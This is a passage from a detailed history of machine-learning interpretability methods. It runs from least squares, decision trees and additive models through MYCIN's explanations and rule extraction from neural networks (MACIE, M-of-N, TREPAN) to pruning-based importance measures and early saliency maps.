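# When the main methods for interpreting machine-learning models were discovered

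## What is an interpretability method, and how is its discovery dated?

Interpretability methods are techniques for explaining, in terms a person can follow, why a machine-learning model produces its outputs. A machine-learning model is a formula or program whose details come from data rather than from a programmer. For example, a bank that wants to predict who will repay a loan gives a computer the records of past borrowers, and a training procedure finds a rule that fits them. The rule may predict well and still be unreadable, because it may contain millions of numbers that no person chose.

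Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, found that "interpretability" had no agreed technical meaning and that different papers used it for different properties. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define it as the ability "to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human". Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, still list the missing definition among the field's open problems. A rough definition is enough for a history. An interpretability method takes a model learned from data and produces a statement about it that a person can read. *Survey on Deep Fuzzy Systems in regression applications* (2022) begins its account of explainable AI in the 1970s with MYCIN, a medical expert system, but this definition excludes expert systems because people wrote their rules by hand.

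### A loan model in two versions

Suppose the bank's records hold two facts about each borrower, annual income and existing debt, both in units of $10,000. Each fact is a feature, meaning one input to the model. The bank settles on a very simple kind of model, a weighted sum, and the training procedure finds the weights that best separate the borrowers who repaid from those who did not:

score = income − 2 × debt

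Applicants with a positive score get a loan. Ana earns $50,000 and owes $20,000, so she scores 5 − 4 = 1 and gets one. Ben earns $30,000 and owes the same amount, so he scores 3 − 4 = −1 and does not. Anybody can understand this model, because for every applicant a dollar of debt lowers the score twice as much as a dollar of income raises it.

A neural network arranges weighted sums in layers. Between the features and the output stand hidden units. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes on an altered version of it, and the output is a weighted sum of what the hidden units pass on. Training starts from arbitrary weights, compares the network's output with what past borrowers actually did, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that shrinks the error, many times over. A tiny network for the same bank might end up like this:

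unit A = max(0, income − 2 × debt)

unit B = max(0, debt − 1)

score = 3 × unit A − unit B

The function "max(0, …)" replaces any negative number with zero. A unit's value is called its activation. For Ana, both units have an activation of 1, which gives a score of 2. For Ben, unit A is 0 and unit B is 1, which gives −1. The network reaches the same two decisions as the weighted sum, but it is harder to say how income affects them.

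One method is to change an input slightly and see how the output changes. The gradient is the rate at which the output changes as each input changes by a small amount. If Ana's income rises by $1,000, or 0.1 units, her score rises by 0.3, so the gradient for income is 3. The same increase in her debt lowers her score by 0.7, so the gradient for debt is −7. Ben's gradient for debt is −1, and his gradient for income is 0 because unit A stays at zero when he earns a little more. Income still matters to Ben's score, since he would have Ana's score if he earned $50,000. In the weighted sum, the gradient equals the weights for every applicant, but in the network it varies between applicants and describes only small changes.

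A patient reader can still work out everything this network does, but nobody could do that for a network with a million weights. Alan Turing foresaw the difficulty in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), when learning machines hardly existed. He proposed educating a simple "child machine" instead of programming an adult mind, and reported teaching one such machine a few things. He wrote that the teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", but can still predict its behaviour to some extent. In ordinary computing, by contrast, the programmer wants a clear picture of the machine's state at each moment. A bank that uses a large network is in the teacher's position, because it can check the predictions against later repayments but cannot tell from the weights why the network turned Ben down.

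### Models that people can read as built

The older response to this difficulty is to use only models that a person can read. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) lists decision trees, rules and linear models as the small set of models that researchers recognise as interpretable. Bau (2024), in *A History of Interpretable Machine Learning*, groups generalized additive models with decision trees.

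Linear regression, which predicts a quantity by a weighted sum of features, is by far the oldest of these. Its usual fitting procedure, least squares, picks the weights that minimize the sum of the squared errors. Adrien-Marie Legendre published least squares in 1805, in a book on the orbits of comets. Lenders that have to justify their decisions still use weighted sums. Lipton cites a 2011 report in which the credit-scoring company FICO gave interpretability as a reason for using logistic regression, a version of the weighted sum for yes-or-no outcomes.

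A decision tree sorts cases by a series of questions. *Fifty Years of Classification and Regression Trees* (Loh, 2014) shows a small one for 150 iris flowers of three species. If a flower's petal is shorter than 2.45 cm, the tree classifies the flower as setosa. If the petal is longer than that but narrower than 1.75 cm, the tree classifies the flower as versicolour, and otherwise as virginica. The tree misclassifies six of the 150 flowers.

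Loh dates the first published algorithm for growing a regression tree, which predicts a number, to 1963. The algorithm was Automatic Interaction Detection, by James Morgan and John Sonquist. It tries every way of dividing the data in two on a single variable, keeps the division that leaves the two groups most uniform, and repeats this within each group until further division gains too little. Morgan, Solenberger and Nagara give a later example in *History and Future of Binary Segmentation Programs*, in which 5,235 heads of families have mean hourly earnings of $13.02. The program first divides them by whether they hold a college degree, and the means are $19.48 for those who do and $10.81 for the rest. Morgan, Solenberger and Nagara also complicate the 1963 date by reporting that William Belson had proposed a segmentation approach in England in 1959 and that the monograph describing the actual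 program came out in 1964.

Statisticians took little notice at first. Loh recounts that one critic showed by simulation that the procedure could fit chance patterns in a dataset. Another objected that when two variables were closely correlated, the tree might show only one, misleading readers about which mattered. Interest revived in 1984 with CART (Classification And Regression Trees), a method by Leo Breiman and colleagues that grows an overly large tree and then prunes it to the size that predicts best on data held back from the fitting.

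Generalized additive models date from 1986. Hastie and Tibshirani (1986), in *Generalized Additive Models*, introduced and named them. Where linear regression multiplies each feature by a fixed weight, their models pass each feature through a smooth curve of its own, and the data determine the shape of the curve:

linear: β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

additive: s₀ + s₁(x₁) + s₂(x₂) + …

For the bank, the income curve might climb steeply up to $60,000 and then flatten, and a loan officer could see this on a single plot. The additive form already existed. Hastie and Tibshirani discuss two related extensions of it by other statisticians, from 1981 and 1985, and cite their own 1984 writings for another way of fitting the generalized version. Separate curves make the model readable, but their sum cannot represent what unit A does in the small network, where the effect of debt depends on income.

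How readable these models are depends on their size. Lipton argues that no linear model, rule list or tree is interpretable by nature, since a deep enough tree or a sum over enough features may be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Molnar and colleagues concede much the same about regressions with hundreds of features. A short weighted sum is easy to read but can still mislead. In Lipton's example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes signs of old age, infancy or weak immunity.

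### Explaining a model after training

The alternative is to let the model be as complicated as it needs to be and explain it afterwards. A post hoc explanation is one computed after training for a model that was not built to be readable. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025) makes the usual distinction, classing linear regression as readable and neural networks among the models that need further techniques after training. Researchers who study the individual parts of a trained network treat it much like a regression, and Molnar and colleagues remark that such work blurs the distinction.

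A post hoc explanation can be useful without describing the mechanism. Lipton compares it to the reasons people give for their own decisions, which may inform a listener while revealing nothing about how the brain reached those decisions. The danger is that a reason can be plausible but false. Doshi-Velez and Kim similarly argue that a feasible explanation of a model may not match the causal structure.

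The literature also distinguishes local from global explanations. A local explanation covers one prediction, such as the refusal of Ben's loan, while a global explanation covers the model's behaviour over a whole dataset, such as how much debt matters to the bank's decisions on average. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that someone who has to justify a particular decision wants a local explanation, while a scientist, or an auditor looking for bias, may want a global one. The two can differ widely. In the small network, a slight rise in income does nothing for Ben but helps Ana a good deal.

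Methods also differ in how much access to the model they need. A model-agnostic method needs only a model's inputs and outputs, so the bank could apply the same method to its weighted sum, its network or a program bought from a supplier who keeps the code secret. *A Categorisation of Post-hoc Explanations for Predictive Models* (2019) contrasts these with model-specific methods, which depend on one kind of algorithm. Any method that reads a network's hidden units is model-specific. This difference matters for dating because a statistician could devise a model-agnostic method with no neural network in mind, and researchers could apply it to networks decades later.

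### Four dates for one discovery

The discovery of an interpretability method can be dated by up to four events. The first statement is the earliest known publication of the idea or formula, in any discipline. The first use on a trained model is the earliest known publication that applies the idea to explain a model learned from data. The naming is the publication that gave the method its current name. Uptake is the time when many researchers or practitioners began to use the method.

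These dates can be decades apart, as an invented example shows. In 1938 a hydrologist publishes a formula that divides the height of a flood among the rivers that fed it. In 1974 a statistician at an insurance company, who has read the hydrologist's work, uses the formula to divide a trained model's predicted claim among the driver's age, car and postcode, and publishes the result in a bulletin that hardly anyone outside the firm sees. In 1999 two computer scientists who have read neither work derive the formula independently and name it the tributary score. In 2012 a student releases free software that computes it, and within three years thousands of analysts have used it. A textbook that credits the computer scientists is right about who named the method but wrong about who first published the formula. Dating the method to 1938 is correct for the formula, but nobody used it to explain a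 trained model until 1974.

Three of these dates depend on how thorough the search for earlier sources was. The date of first use moves earlier if a historian finds an older bulletin, and moves later only if the earlier claim proves mistaken. Uptake is vaguer and rarely belongs to one year. Molnar and colleagues, for example, judge the growth of the whole field from counts of papers and Google searches. A paper may also circulate as a preprint or technical report for a year or more before a journal or conference publishes it, in which case the first public version sets the date.

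An idea that its inventor keeps private has no date of this kind. For example, Carl Friedrich Gauss published least squares in 1809, four years after Legendre, but claimed to have used it since 1795. Stigler (1981), in *Gauss and the Invention of Least Squares*, tested the claim on French survey measurements from which Gauss had published results in 1799. Least squares with the approximation usual at the time did not reproduce Gauss's figures. With a finer approximation, one of Stigler's attempts matched Gauss's length for the quarter-meridian exactly, but no attempt matched both that length and his figure for the Earth's flattening. Stigler concluded that Gauss probably had the method first but failed to convey its importance to anyone. In 1806, an astronomer whom Gauss later said he had told about the method was still crediting Legendre and using Legendre's French name for it. The method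 is dated to 1805 because other people could read Legendre's book and use what it described.

This is a rough chronology of the main interpretability methods. The Shapley value dates from the 1950s, long before anyone applied it to a trained model. Researchers began to extract rules from neural networks, and to measure how a network's output depends on its inputs, in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Permutation importance followed in 2001. Gradient heatmaps for image networks, local surrogates, counterfactual explanations, probes and the wide use of Shapley values all date from the 2010s, and the field grew quickly after 2012. Circuits and sparse autoencoders became major research subjects in the 2020s.

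## When were rules first extracted from neural networks?

Stephen Gallant, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, was extracting rules from trained neural networks by 1987. He and later researchers wanted networks to match the expert systems of the 1970s, whose hand-written if-then rules had set the standard for explanations by computers.

### Explanations from hand-written rules

In 1972, a group at Stanford began work on MYCIN, a medical expert system that advised physicians on which bacteria might be causing an infection and which drugs to prescribe. It had about 200 rules in 1975, according to Hansen and Rieger's *Interpretability in intelligent systems*. One rule was that if an organism is gram-negative (the result of a staining test) and spherical, there is strong evidence, with a weight of 0.8, that it is *Neisseria*. MYCIN worked backwards from its goal. To identify an organism,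 it checked the conditions of the rules that could identify one. If it lacked a fact, it tried other rules that might supply it or asked the physician.

The explanations started as a debugging aid. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective by members of the project, recounts that by 1973 Edward Shortliffe had added a command that displayed the current rule in LISP, a programming language. The group then realised that an English version would show a physician why the program needed a particular fact. Randall Davis turned the command into WHY and added a second command, HOW. By 1975 explanation was a major topic of the group's publications.

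*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a session in which a physician types WHY when the program's fifteenth question asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The program prints the rule it is trying to apply. It has already established that the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen. If the patient also did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strong evidence that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria. A second WHY brings up the rule that uses the family to identify the organism. The physician then types HOW to find the source of the fact about oxygen, and the program prints the rule that produced it. When the physician types HOW for the staining result, the program prints only "You said so" and the number of the question.

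Both commands used a record of the consultation, stored as a tree. Each goal had its own place in the tree, with the rules that MYCIN had tried for it and any further goals those rules had raised. WHY moved up the tree and HOW moved down. The programmers had built all the rules from about 60 standard components and written an English template for each component, so the program could translate any rule into English automatically. The explanation matched the reasoning closely because the program printed the rule it had used.

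MYCIN could not justify the rules themselves. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* describes such rules as condensed versions of underlying models of disease that MYCIN did not contain. *Producing Explanations and Justifications of Expert Consulting Programs* (Swartout, 1981) examines the same problem in a program that recommended doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in excess. The program could report that it had set a "factor of reduction" to 0.75 because the patient's calcium was high, but it could not explain why high calcium called for less of the drug. Its programmers had known the reason, but the program worked without it. The journal version, *XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983), compares this to baking a cake from a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for.

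His solution, XPLAIN, wrote the dosing program and kept a record of how it had done so. It started from a model of cause and effect in the heart and a set of general principles of treatment. One principle was to look for any condition that adds to a dangerous effect of the drug, and to lower the dose for patients who have it. XPLAIN searched the causal model and found two such conditions, high calcium and low potassium. It then wrote a test for each into the dosing program and saved the chain of causes that had led to the test. A physician who typed "why?" when the program requested the patient's potassium level was shown the medical reason, which is that low potassium and digitalis both make parts of the heart other than its natural pacemaker more likely to set its rhythm, and this can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a lethal disturbance. Hansen and Rieger call the evidence for XPLAIN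 anecdotal but convincing.

### The first rules from trained networks

A network trained on patient records contains no rules or medical reasons to print in answer to WHY. Researchers had inspected the weights of small networks by hand in 1986, but no one could expect a physician to do that during a consultation. Networks were still attractive because writing rules by hand was the slowest and most expensive part of building an expert system.

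Gallant's *Automated Generation of Connectionist Expert Systems For Problems Involving Noise and Redundancy* (1987) describes MACIE, a program that used a trained network in place of hand-written rules. MACIE requested missing facts, drew conclusions and justified them with if-then rules. Gallant found it "amusing" that the program could produce such rules when its knowledge base contained none.

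His paper does not explain how MACIE composed the rules, but a small example in it shows how weights can support one. There are three possible conclusions, G1 to G3, and three facts, V1 to V3, each worth +1 if true and −1 if false. The conclusion with the highest sum wins:

G1 = −1 + 2 × V1 + 2 × V2 + 5 × V3

G2 = −2 + 2 × V1 − V2 − 5 × V3

G3 = 1 + 3 × V1 + 3 × V2 − 4 × V3

Suppose the user has reported only that V2 is true. Ignoring the unknown facts, G3 has a score of 4 and G2 has a score of −3, a gap of 7. V1 and V3 together can change that gap by at most 2, so G2 cannot win. MACIE can reject G2 immediately, and anyone can derive the rule "if V2 is true, G2 is false", which no expert wrote.

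Gallant tested the network on an imaginary lemonade factory, where it had to use readings from eight unreliable gauges to identify which of eight faults, if any, had occurred. It scored about 810 out of 1,000, compared with 513 for always choosing the most common answer. He did not test whether the rules helped anyone. Hansen and Rieger cite Gallant's 1988 article, *Connectionist Expert Systems*, but MACIE was producing rules by June 1987. Gallant credits the system to a conference paper and a patent application from 1985, so it may have produced rules even earlier.

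MACIE's rules were local explanations because they justified one conclusion at a time. In 1988, Kazumi Saito and Ryohei Nakano attempted a global explanation of a network for medical diagnosis. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, report that Saito and Nakano formed rules leading directly from the network's inputs to its outputs. Saito and Nakano allowed at most four conditions per rule but still obtained more than 400 rules for one of the network's 23 outputs. LiMin Fu published a similar method in 1991.

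Towell and Shavlik grouped these methods under the name "subset" and wrote their own version for comparison. Subset methods assume that every activation is close to 0 or 1, so a connection carries either its full weight or nothing, and a unit turns on when the weights it receives add up to more than a threshold. The methods search for sets of inputs that are enough to turn the unit on regardless of the other inputs.

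Take a unit with ten yes/no inputs, each with a weight of 2, and a threshold of 9. The search begins with single inputs, which contribute 2 and are not enough. The 45 pairs contribute 4, the 120 sets of three contribute 6, and the 210 sets of four contribute 8, so all of these fail as well. Any five inputs contribute 10, which exceeds the threshold, and there are 252 ways to choose five inputs from ten. The search therefore returns 252 rules:

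if inputs 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 are on, the unit is on

if inputs 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 are on, the unit is on

… and so on

Larger sets also work, but the search discards them because a rule with five inputs already covers each of them. To handle negative weights, the search takes each sufficient set of positive inputs and finds the sets of negative inputs that would cancel it. The rule then requires at least one input in each of those negative sets to be off.

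The number of possible sets doubles with each additional input. A unit with twenty inputs of weight 2 and a threshold of 19 would need 184,756 rules. All the subset programs therefore took shortcuts, which had drawbacks. Saito and Nakano's limit of four conditions per rule would leave no rules for the ten-input unit, because every rule needs five.

### M-of-N rules

A single rule describes the ten-input unit completely: the unit is on if at least 5 of its 10 inputs are on. This is an M-of-N rule, which holds when at least M of its N conditions are true. Ordinary "all of these" and "any of these" rules are special cases, with M = N and M = 1. Towell and Shavlik noticed that the output of subset search often contained M-of-N patterns implicitly, and designed an algorithm to look for them directly.

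The idea had precedents in 1991. Patrick Murphy and Michael Pazzani grew decision trees with M-of-N questions, and Clayton McMillan, Michael Mozer and Paul Smolensky extracted rules from specially designed networks by sorting the weights into one large positive group and one group of zeros. Towell and Shavlik's own method also predates their 1993 article. They presented an earlier version in a 1991 conference paper, *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, and Shavlik listed "the NofM algorithm" among the keywords of *A Framework for Combining Symbolic and Neural Learning* (1992).

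They applied it to networks that were easier to read than most. Their earlier program, KBANN, translated a rough set of hand-written rules into a network whose units stood for the rules' conditions and conclusions. Training then corrected the weights. As long as training did not change what the units stood for, the hidden units already had names that could appear in the extracted rules.

The algorithm has six steps, which Towell and Shavlik illustrate with a unit that has seven inputs:

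1. It groups connections with similar weights, merging the closest groups until none are within 0.25 of each other.
2. It replaces each weight with the average of its group. The example unit now has three inputs of weight 6.1 and four of weight 1.1.
3. It removes groups that make no difference. If the threshold is 11, one heavy input and all four light ones add up to 10.5, which is too little, while two heavy inputs add up to 12.2, which is enough without any help. The light inputs can never decide the matter, so they go. A further check removes groups that the unit never needs for any of the training examples.
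4. It retrains the thresholds while holding the weights fixed, because the earlier steps may have shifted the point at which a unit switches on.
5. It writes each unit as a rule with weights. In this case the unit is on if 6.1 times the number of active heavy inputs exceeds 11.
6. It removes the weights where it can, which leaves "if at least 2 of these 3 inputs are on".

Towell and Shavlik tested the method on two problems in molecular biology. One was to recognise promoters, short stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins. They had 53 promoters and 53 other sequences, each 57 letters long. The starting rules, which came from the biological literature, recognised none of the promoters. The other problem was to find splice junctions, the boundaries between the DNA a cell keeps when it makes a protein and the DNA it cuts out. They used 1,000 examples, and the starting rules classified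 61 per cent of them correctly.

On new promoter sequences, the M-of-N rules were about as accurate as the network and significantly more accurate than the rules from every other method. On splice junctions they performed as well as the network, but so did C4.5, a standard program that builds decision trees directly from data. Subset search did significantly worse than the network on both problems.

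The M-of-N rule sets were also much shorter. For the promoters, subset search produced 322 rules with 1,582 conditions, while one M-of-N extraction from a network of about 3,000 connections produced nine rules, some of which still had weights. The nine rules omitted a hypothesis about the twist of the DNA that had been among the starting rules. Towell and Shavlik took this as evidence that DNA outside the two main binding sites matters less than the hypothesis implied.

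Their other measure was fidelity, the share of cases in which the extracted rules give the same answer as the network. On the training examples, the M-of-N rules reached 99 per cent for promoters and 93 per cent for splice junctions, compared with about 87 per cent for subset search on both. But when the network was wrong, the M-of-N rules gave the same answer only 10 per cent of the time for promoters and 31 per cent for splice junctions. This is fine for somebody who wants good rules about DNA, but not for an engineer who wants to know why the network makes mistakes, because the rules usually don't reproduce them.

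In some of their tests, the rules classified new examples better than the network did. Towell and Shavlik attribute this to the removal of unimportant connections, which also removes chance patterns the network picked up from its training data. Extraction is therefore partly a way of improving a model, and the more the rules improve on the original network, the less accurately they describe it.

### Querying the network

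Sebastian Thrun's *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* (1995) described a way to prove that a rule holds for a network. The method, validity interval analysis, gives each unit a range of possible activations and works out how the ranges constrain one another. Suppose the proposed rule for the small loan network from the previous section is that the bank refuses anyone who earns at most $40,000 and owes at least $20,000. In units of $10,000, income is at most 4 and debt is at least 2, so unit A, max(0, income − 2 × debt), must be 0. Unit B, max(0, debt − 1), is at least 1. The score, 3 × unit A − unit B, is therefore at most −1, and the rule holds for every applicant it covers, including those who appear in no dataset. In larger networks, the ranges may be too wide for the method to confirm a correct rule. Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik also objected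 that Thrun had no procedure for finding a short set of rules to check.

Craven and Shavlik treated rule extraction as a learning problem in *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks* (1994). A trained network will produce an output for any input, so a second learning program can use it as an unlimited source of examples. The following year, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1995), they applied this idea in TREPAN, which grows a decision tree to imitate a network. TREPAN was also the main contribution of Craven's doctoral thesis (1996).

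If the bank applied TREPAN to its loan network, the program would first take the records of past borrowers and replace the actual outcomes with the network's outputs, because the aim is to explain the network. It would then find the single question that best separates the people the network accepts from those it refuses, such as whether debt exceeds $20,000. Next, it would try adding conditions to make an M-of-N question and keep the changes that improve the separation.

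An ordinary decision tree runs short of data as it grows because each question divides the remaining cases. TREPAN generates more cases to make up the shortage. If only eight past borrowers owe more than $20,000 and earn between $60,000 and $70,000, it generates more applicants who fit that description and runs the network on them. In their experiments, Craven and Shavlik required at least 1,000 cases, counting both real and generated ones, before TREPAN chose any question.

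To choose where to grow the tree next, TREPAN scores each unfinished branch by multiplying the share of cases that reach it by the share of those cases on which the tree's and the network's outputs differ. If 40 per cent of cases reach a branch and the outputs differ on 10 per cent of those, the branch scores 0.04. A branch that only 10 per cent of cases reach, but where the outputs differ on 50 per cent of them, scores 0.05, so it gets the next question. A branch is finished when nearly all its cases have the same output, and the whole tree stops growing when it reaches a size limit, which was 15 questions in the experiments.

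Craven and Shavlik tried TREPAN on heart disease (303 patients), a larger set of promoters (468 sequences), protein-coding DNA (20,000 examples) and voting records from the US Congress (435 members). They measured accuracy and fidelity on cases held back from training. They again compared TREPAN with C4.5, which grew trees directly from the data.

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Questions in tree: C4.5 / TREPAN |
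|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 / 11.8 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 / 9.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 / 10.0 |
| Voting | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 / 11.2 |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all four tasks, significantly so on every task except promoters, and they contained fewer questions. Training a network first and copying it therefore produced a better tree on these tasks. But the tree was always less accurate than the network, and on promoters it disagreed with the network on one case in seven. Another weakness is that TREPAN draws each feature's value separately when it invents cases. For the bank, this could produce many applicants with combinations of income and debt that rarely occur, and the tree might use its few questions on them.

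TREPAN does not use the network's weights, and Craven and Shavlik suggested that it could also explain other kinds of opaque model, though they did not test this. It is therefore an early example of what later researchers called a global surrogate, a simple model that people read in place of a complicated one. LIME, from 2016, instead fits a simple model around a single prediction.

Robert Andrews, Joachim Diederich and Alan Tickle introduced the field's standard terms in a 1995 survey. A decompositional method, such as M-of-N, extracts a rule for each hidden and output unit and then combines the rules. A pedagogical method treats the network as a single block and looks for rules that connect its inputs to its outputs. TREPAN fits this description. So does Saito and Nakano's method, although Towell and Shavlik grouped it with subset search. An eclectic method combines the two approaches,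 for example by using the weights to decide which inputs to examine. Some methods are hard to classify. Thrun's rules, for example, connect inputs to outputs, but his proofs depend on the weights. In current terms, decompositional methods are model-specific and purely pedagogical methods are model-agnostic.

### Why rule extraction lost ground

Decompositional methods depended on properties that most later networks lack. Subset search and M-of-N need units that are either on or off. Unit A in the loan network can take any value from zero upwards, and a rule based only on whether it is active does not distinguish an applicant who barely qualifies from one who qualifies easily. Towell and Shavlik also took their names for hidden units from the hand-written rules they started with. A network trained from arbitrary weights has no such names, so an extracted rule might be "if 3 of units 12, 40,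 41 and 77 are on, unit 8 is on", which explains very little.

Pedagogical methods avoid both problems but still need inputs that mean something to a person, such as debt or a particular letter of DNA. A small photograph of 200 by 200 pixels has 40,000 features, compared with 64 in the largest of Craven and Shavlik's tasks, and no single pixel is worth asking about because the object could be anywhere in the picture. Hansen and Rieger make this point about images, sound and text, where neural networks do best, and add that trees lose their appeal once they become complex.

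Keeping extracted rules faithful to the network also conflicts with keeping them short, as Towell and Shavlik recognised in 1993. The rules always differ somewhat from the network unless they copy it in full, and a closer match generally takes many more rules. With networks of a few thousand connections, the compromise was often acceptable. *Understanding Time-Series Networks* reports a TREPAN tree that predicted the exchange rate between the dollar and the German mark as accurately as the network it came from. A short list of rules would have to leave out far more of what a network with billions of weights can do.

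Surrogate trees remain practical in 2026 for models whose inputs are tables of named features, such as lenders' credit models. A bank can still fit a tree of fifteen questions to its model's outputs without seeing the model's weights. The bank should measure fidelity separately on the applicants the model misjudged, because the M-of-N rules matched their network least often on the cases the network got wrong.

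## When did researchers first measure how a network depends on its inputs?

Researchers were measuring how much a trained network depends on each of its inputs by 1988. These measures gave a single number for each input or internal part, whereas rule extraction was meant to produce a readable version of the whole network. Most of their inventors wanted to know which inputs or parts they could delete, because a network with fewer parts runs faster and often predicts new cases better. Ecologists, engineers and brain researchers later used the same measures as evidence about the world.

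### Removing units

The most direct way to measure a part's importance is to take it out. Mozer and Smolensky, in *Skeletonization*, a paper for a conference in Denver in 1988, defined the relevance of a unit, which could be an input or a hidden unit, by the error on the training examples:

relevance = error without the unit − error with the unit

The small loan network grants a loan only if the score is positive. Suppose it should accept Ana and refuse Ben, and its error is the number of wrong decisions. Without unit A, Ana's score falls from 2 to −1 and the network wrongly refuses her, so unit A has a relevance of 1. Without unit B, Ana scores 3 and Ben scores 0, so both decisions stay the same and unit B has a relevance of 0.

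This calculation takes a full pass through the training data for each unit, so Mozer and Smolensky approximated it. Imagine a dial on each unit that multiplies its activation, with 1 as the normal setting and 0 as removal. They took the gradient of the error at 1 and assumed that the error would keep changing at that rate all the way to 0:

relevance ≈ −(gradient of the error with respect to the dial, at setting 1)

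The procedure that adjusts the weights during training can also compute this gradient for every unit at once. But networks usually learn by minimising the squared error, and its gradient shrinks towards zero as the error does. Mozer and Smolensky therefore trained with the squared error but measured relevance with the absolute error. In one test, the output had to be on when the first two of four inputs were on, or when all four were off. One hidden unit learned the rule and another learned the single exception. With the absolute error, the rule unit had a relevance of 1.49 and the exception unit 0.17. With the squared error, the values were 0.029 and 0.033, which wrongly ranked the exception unit above the rule unit.

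Another test showed that large weights can be misleading. The first of four inputs matched the correct output perfectly, and the others had correlations of 0.6, 0.2 and 0 with that output. The network needed only the first input, but after training, the weights from the four inputs decreased with the correlations, at 3.15, 1.23, 0.83 and −0.01. The approximate relevance was 0.46 for the first input and within 0.03 of zero for each of the others.

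To build a "skeleton" network, Mozer and Smolensky removed the least relevant unit, retrained the network and repeated the process. They tried this on a puzzle in which the network had to tell eastbound trains from westbound ones by seven features. A long car and a triangular load were enough to tell them apart, and so were an open car and white wheels. The procedure reached one of these pairs in all 100 runs, while random removal would be expected to reach one in 9.5 per cent of runs. However, anyone who saw only one run might conclude that the network could not have used the other pair. Mozer and Smolensky also had to decide in advance how many units to remove.

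### Removing weights

At the same conference a year later, Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, applied the idea to individual weights. They called a weight's importance its saliency and defined it as the change in the error when the weight is deleted. Testing thousands of weights one by one would have taken too long, so they used a standard formula for the effect of small changes:

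change in error = Σ gᵢδᵢ + ½ Σ hᵢᵢδᵢ² + ½ Σ hᵢⱼδᵢδⱼ + smaller terms

Here δᵢ is the change in weight i, gᵢ is the gradient of the error for that weight, and hᵢᵢ is the curvature, meaning the rate at which the gradient itself changes. The third sum covers pairs of different weights. Le Cun and colleagues simplified the formula with three assumptions. They took training to be complete, so the gradients are zero and the first sum disappears. They ignored the interactions in the third sum, and they ignored the smaller terms. Deleting a weight u changes it by −u, which leaves:

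saliency = h × u² / 2

A weight of 2 with a curvature of 0.1 has a saliency of 0.2, while a weight of 0.5 with a curvature of 8 has a saliency of 1. The smaller weight matters five times as much, but the usual practice of deleting the smallest weights first would have removed it.

They tested the method on a network that read handwritten digits and had 2,578 adjustable weights. Deleting the least salient weights first raised the error much less than deleting the smallest weights first. The formula predicted the increase in error well for about the first 800 deletions, after which interactions between weights became too important to ignore. With retraining, the network performed almost as well after losing 1,500 weights as it had before.

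Le Cun and colleagues also used saliency to examine an earlier digit-recognition network with 10,000 weights and found, to their surprise, that several large groups of weights were expendable. They removed an entire layer, which halved the number of weights. The squared error on new digits rose by half, but the network misread fewer of them.

Optimal Brain Surgeon, which Babak Hassibi and David Stork described in *Second Order Derivatives for Network Pruning* (1993), took the interactions between weights into account. On a small test network, it always deleted the right weights, while Optimal Brain Damage and deletion by size sometimes deleted the wrong ones. By November 1995, the manual of a neural-network simulator from Stuttgart had a page, *Skeletonization* (1995), that explained Mozer and Smolensky's method alongside Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon, so pruning had spread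 beyond its inventors' laboratories.

### The first saliency maps

Mørch, Kjems and colleagues, a group based in Copenhagen, used saliency to study the brain in *Visualization of neural networks using saliency maps* (1995). They had two sets of 64 PET scans, which are three-dimensional images of brain activity. Each set came from eight people, scanned eight times each. They trained one network to predict from a scan how fast the person was moving their eyes, and another to tell whether the person was resting or tapping their fingers together.

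They defined the saliency of an input as "the change in the cost-function when the i'th input channel is removed". The cost function is the error that training minimises, and here each input was a voxel, a small cube of the brain image. The definition includes retraining:

saliency of voxel i = error after removing voxel i and retraining − error of the full network

Retraining matters because a network that loses one input may learn to get the same information from another. But Mørch and colleagues could not retrain the network once for each of the 34,863 usable voxels in an eye-movement scan. They argued that they could skip retraining because neighbouring voxels are so similar that losing one hardly changes the best weights. They then estimated the effect of each removal with a formula like the one in *Optimal Brain Damage*. This time the gradient term was useful, because training had brought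 the gradient to zero for the network's few weights but not for each voxel's separate contribution.

The first-order approximation multiplies that gradient by the size of the voxel's contribution. On three slices of the brain, Mørch and colleagues compared it with a second-order approximation, which adds curvature, and with the error they measured after removing each voxel. The three methods produced almost identical maps. When they tested one slice at nine resolutions, both approximations improved as the number of voxels grew, and for large numbers the first-order one was enough. They did not retrain the network in any of these tests, so the results support using the gradient but not the argument for skipping retraining.

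The map for eye movements highlighted the visual cortex, and the map for finger tapping highlighted the area that controls movement and touch. The eye-movement result agreed with other analyses of the same scans. Each map was a global explanation of a network, whereas the image saliency maps that appeared in 2013 show the gradient of the output for one picture.

Romero and Sopena (2008) noted in *Performing Feature Selection With Multilayer Perceptrons* that researchers who chose inputs for smaller networks also rarely retrained the network. They found that retraining it without each feature before measuring that feature's saliency significantly improved the results.

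### Gradients of the output

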